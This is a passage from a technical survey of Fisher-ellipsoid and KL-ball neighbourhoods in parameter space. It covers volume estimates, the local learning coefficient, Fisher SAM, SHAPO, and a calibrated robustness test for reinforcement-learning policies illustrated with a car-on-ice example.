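Setting P proportional to F^(−1/2) is the obvious choice because the KL ball is approximately a Fisher ellipsoid, but doing this with the full Fisher matrix hardly improved the estimate on a small digit classifier with 4,810 weights. Using only the matrix's diagonal worked much better, as did using the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the centre may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region. The Fisher matrix may therefore not accurately indicate how far the KL region extends, even at 0.01 nats.

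### Infinite volume and the choice of prior

The volume can also be infinite. Some pixels are blank in every test image of the digits, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the measured KL. Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace ordinary volume with the probability that weights drawn from the network's Gaussian initialisation distribution land in the region.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance is 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸) for a threshold of 0.01 nats. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits used to store each weight in single precision. But the true probability is probably higher than the estimate, and the Gaussian gives very little probability to weights that training has moved far from their initial scale, so we can't conclude that the weights need that much precision.

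Whether a policy belongs to the KL set depends only on its behaviour and the choice of states, but the set's volume also depends on the parameters. In the two-weight policy from earlier, weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) define the same policy. With σ = 1, the regions around them where the KL divergence at s = 1 is below 0.01 nats have the same area, about 0.4. But if both weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the chance of landing in the region around (1, 1) is about 2%, compared with less than 1 in 10²⁹⁰ for the region around (100, 0.01). The areas are equal only because the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight. With ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the same rescaling would multiply the volume by 10¹⁸.

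Comparing volumes makes more sense for networks with the same architecture and prior. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally, and trained a "poisoned" version to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume, although its volume was larger than the normal network's until about 30,000 training steps. Volume also fell during ordinary training, as the networks learned more. A small volume can therefore indicate either skill or overfitting, and it contains no information about reward.

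### How quickly the volume shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how quickly the volume shrinks instead of how large it is. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of a local minimum. For small c, and ignoring possible logarithmic factors,

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so making the tolerance 16 times smaller reduces the area to a sixteenth. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change reduces the area to half. An ordinary quadratic minimum with n parameters has λ = n/2, and directions that don't change the loss reduce λ. Unlike the volume, λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible relabelling of the parameters.

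Scherlis and Belrose found that on Pythia, volume scaled with the KL threshold ε with an exponent consistent with n/2, although estimates of λ for real networks are lower. They suggest the difference comes from using KL instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian prior. The estimator could also be responsible, because KL grows with the square of the distance along almost any random direction, even if most of the network's directions have no effect. The distance r at which KL reaches ε is then proportional to √ε, and rⁿ to ε^(n/2).

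In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to policies by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. They trained agents to find cheese in a grid, where the cheese was often in the top-left corner. The agents first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the estimates of λ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these three stages.

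The best policy therefore had the highest λ, so a low λ doesn't indicate a good policy. In the final stage, the estimate of λ drifted down while the policy barely changed, which suggests that training can change how return depends on the weights without changing behaviour much. But λ describes the limit of very small tolerances, so it doesn't measure how much return a policy loses at a KL divergence of 0.01.

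### Training against the worst step in the Fisher ellipsoid

Fisher SAM, the method of Kim and colleagues, trains against δ*, the most damaging step in the Fisher ellipsoid derived earlier. It computes the gradient of the loss L at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta+\delta^*)$$

Here α is the learning rate. In a toy problem, the parameters were the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, so the ellipsoid grew with the standard deviation. When both methods started with a large standard deviation, Fisher SAM reached a broad minimum, while ordinary SAM searched too small a region and ended in a sharp minimum.

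Kim and colleagues then trained eight image classifiers on each of two datasets. Fisher SAM matched or beat SAM every time, usually by less than half a percentage point. When they moved the trained weights of one classifier in a damaging direction, the version trained with Fisher SAM also lost the least accuracy.

The version of Fisher SAM used in the experiments was probably much closer to a Euclidean ball than the theory suggests. For each weight, it replaces the inverse Fisher entry with 1/(1+ηf), where f is the square of that weight's batch gradient and η is usually 1. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over a million weights, each f is 10⁻⁶ and every entry is about 0.999999. *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) calls this approximation ad hoc. On CIFAR-10, Fisher SAM also used twice SAM's radius, so some of its advantage there may have come from searching a larger ball.

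*Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) later compared the methods on three networks with two kinds of data augmentation and found little difference. Each method was more accurate in three of the six comparisons, and no gap exceeded 0.34 percentage points. Perturbing only the normalisation layers, about 0.1% of the weights, often improved accuracy further but did not reduce sharpness as much. This casts doubt on whether flatness is the main reason SAM helps.

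Dufort-Labbé and colleagues separated the effect of the neighbourhood from that of the training update. On one network, SAM scored 81.13% and Fisher SAM 80.89%. Using their learned metric only to choose the perturbation gave 81.23%, and using it for the update as well gave 81.82%. Most of the improvement over SAM therefore came from the update.

### Fisher perturbations for policies

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning to make exploration safer. Its objective is reward minus a penalty for unsafe events. At each update, it chooses the perturbation within a Fisher ellipsoid that most lowers TRPO's surrogate for this objective.

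They illustrate the effect with a Gaussian policy and a perturbation that moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. If an action three standard deviations from the mean is harmful, the perturbation moves the mean towards it, and the gradient is 30% larger than it would be without the perturbation. If the action is beneficial, the perturbation moves the mean away, and the gradient is 24% smaller. Rare harmful actions therefore count for more in training. This calculation treats each action separately, whereas in practice all the actions in a batch share one perturbation.

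Mani and colleagues added the method to several safe-exploration algorithms and ran each five times on two navigation tasks and two simulated walking robots. It improved safety, performance or both, and Fisher perturbations consistently did better than Euclidean ones. The comparison with the original algorithms is slightly biased towards the new method, because they tuned its two extra settings and left the original settings fixed. They measured harm during training but not how well the finished policies withstand changes.

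One argument against the Euclidean ball is that a short step in parameter space can produce a large KL divergence in some state, which makes the surrogate unreliable. The Fisher ellipsoid doesn't prevent this either, because it limits only the KL averaged over states.

Both kinds of neighbourhood also appear in recent work on language models. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) perturbs the weights within a Euclidean ball. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for a policy whose reward stays high across a KL neighbourhood, so that later fine-tuning does less damage. It derives an objective from the worst case instead of searching for a bad set of weights. This objective gives exponentially more weight to low-reward responses, much like the formula for the worst policy in a KL ball.

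### A calibrated robustness test

The same combination gives a way to test a finished policy:

1. **Name the threat.** Decide what might change the policy, how large a KL divergence ε to allow, and whether the average loss or the worst loss matters.
2. **Collect two sets of states.** Record one set by running the original policy. Take the other from conditions that are rare in normal use but could matter, such as ice for a car.
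3. **Choose directions in parameter space.** Draw some at random and search for damaging ones. If the threat is further training, include the algorithm's own updates, as in the post-update return distribution.
4. **Scale each step.** Lengthen it until the exact expected KL on the first set of states reaches ε. Set a maximum length, because some directions may never reach ε.
5. **Run each changed policy and measure its return.** Recorded data alone can't show what happens when the policy reaches new states.
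6. **Report more than the return.** Give each step's length, its mean and largest KL over the recorded states, and its mean KL on the second set.

Most of the computation goes into running the policies. A good starting point for finding damaging directions is −F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information matrix and g is the gradient of return. At a maximum of return, g is zero, so the search has to use curvature or try many candidate directions.

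A small example shows what calibration does. A car is on dry road for 99% of steps and on ice for 1%. Its policy is Gaussian with σ = 1 and has one mean steering action for each surface. Shifting the mean on ice by x lowers return by 10x², while small shifts on dry road have no effect. Network A stores both means directly. Network B defines the same policy but stores the ice mean divided by 10, so the same parameter step moves the steering on ice ten times as far.

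| Drop in return | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length 0.1, average over random directions | 0.05 | 5 |
| Euclidean length 0.1, worst direction | 0.1 | 10 |
| Expected KL 0.01, average over random directions | 1.8 | 10 |
| Expected KL 0.01, worst direction | 20 | 20 |
| Expected KL 0.01, average over directions drawn with covariance F⁻¹ | 10 | 10 |

At a fixed Euclidean length, B looks 100 times as fragile as A. After calibration, the two networks have the same worst case, because both can produce the same policies within the KL limit. The worst step changes the policy only on ice, where it shifts the mean by 1.41 and produces a KL divergence of 1 nat, 100 times the average. On a second set of states that is half ice, the expected KL would be 0.5 nats. The extra measurements in step 6 would therefore detect a danger that is not apparent from the average of 0.01 nats.

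The averages over random directions still differ by more than a factor of five. Calibration sets the length of each step, but the parameterisation still affects which directions are likely. In A, most random steps reach the KL limit through changes on dry road, before the steering on ice changes much. In a large network, a direction's typical share of the total KL divergence is roughly its Fisher eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Ordinary random steps therefore mainly test the most sensitive directions, for the same reason that the volume estimator misses the long axes of its region.

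Drawing directions with covariance F⁻¹ spreads the budget evenly and removes this dependence for small steps, as the last row of the table shows. But it requires an estimate of F and a way to handle directions with no measured effect, and damping would bring back some dependence on the parameterisation. Reporting the average under both ways of drawing directions is therefore worthwhile, because a large gap would show that the result depends on the sampling.
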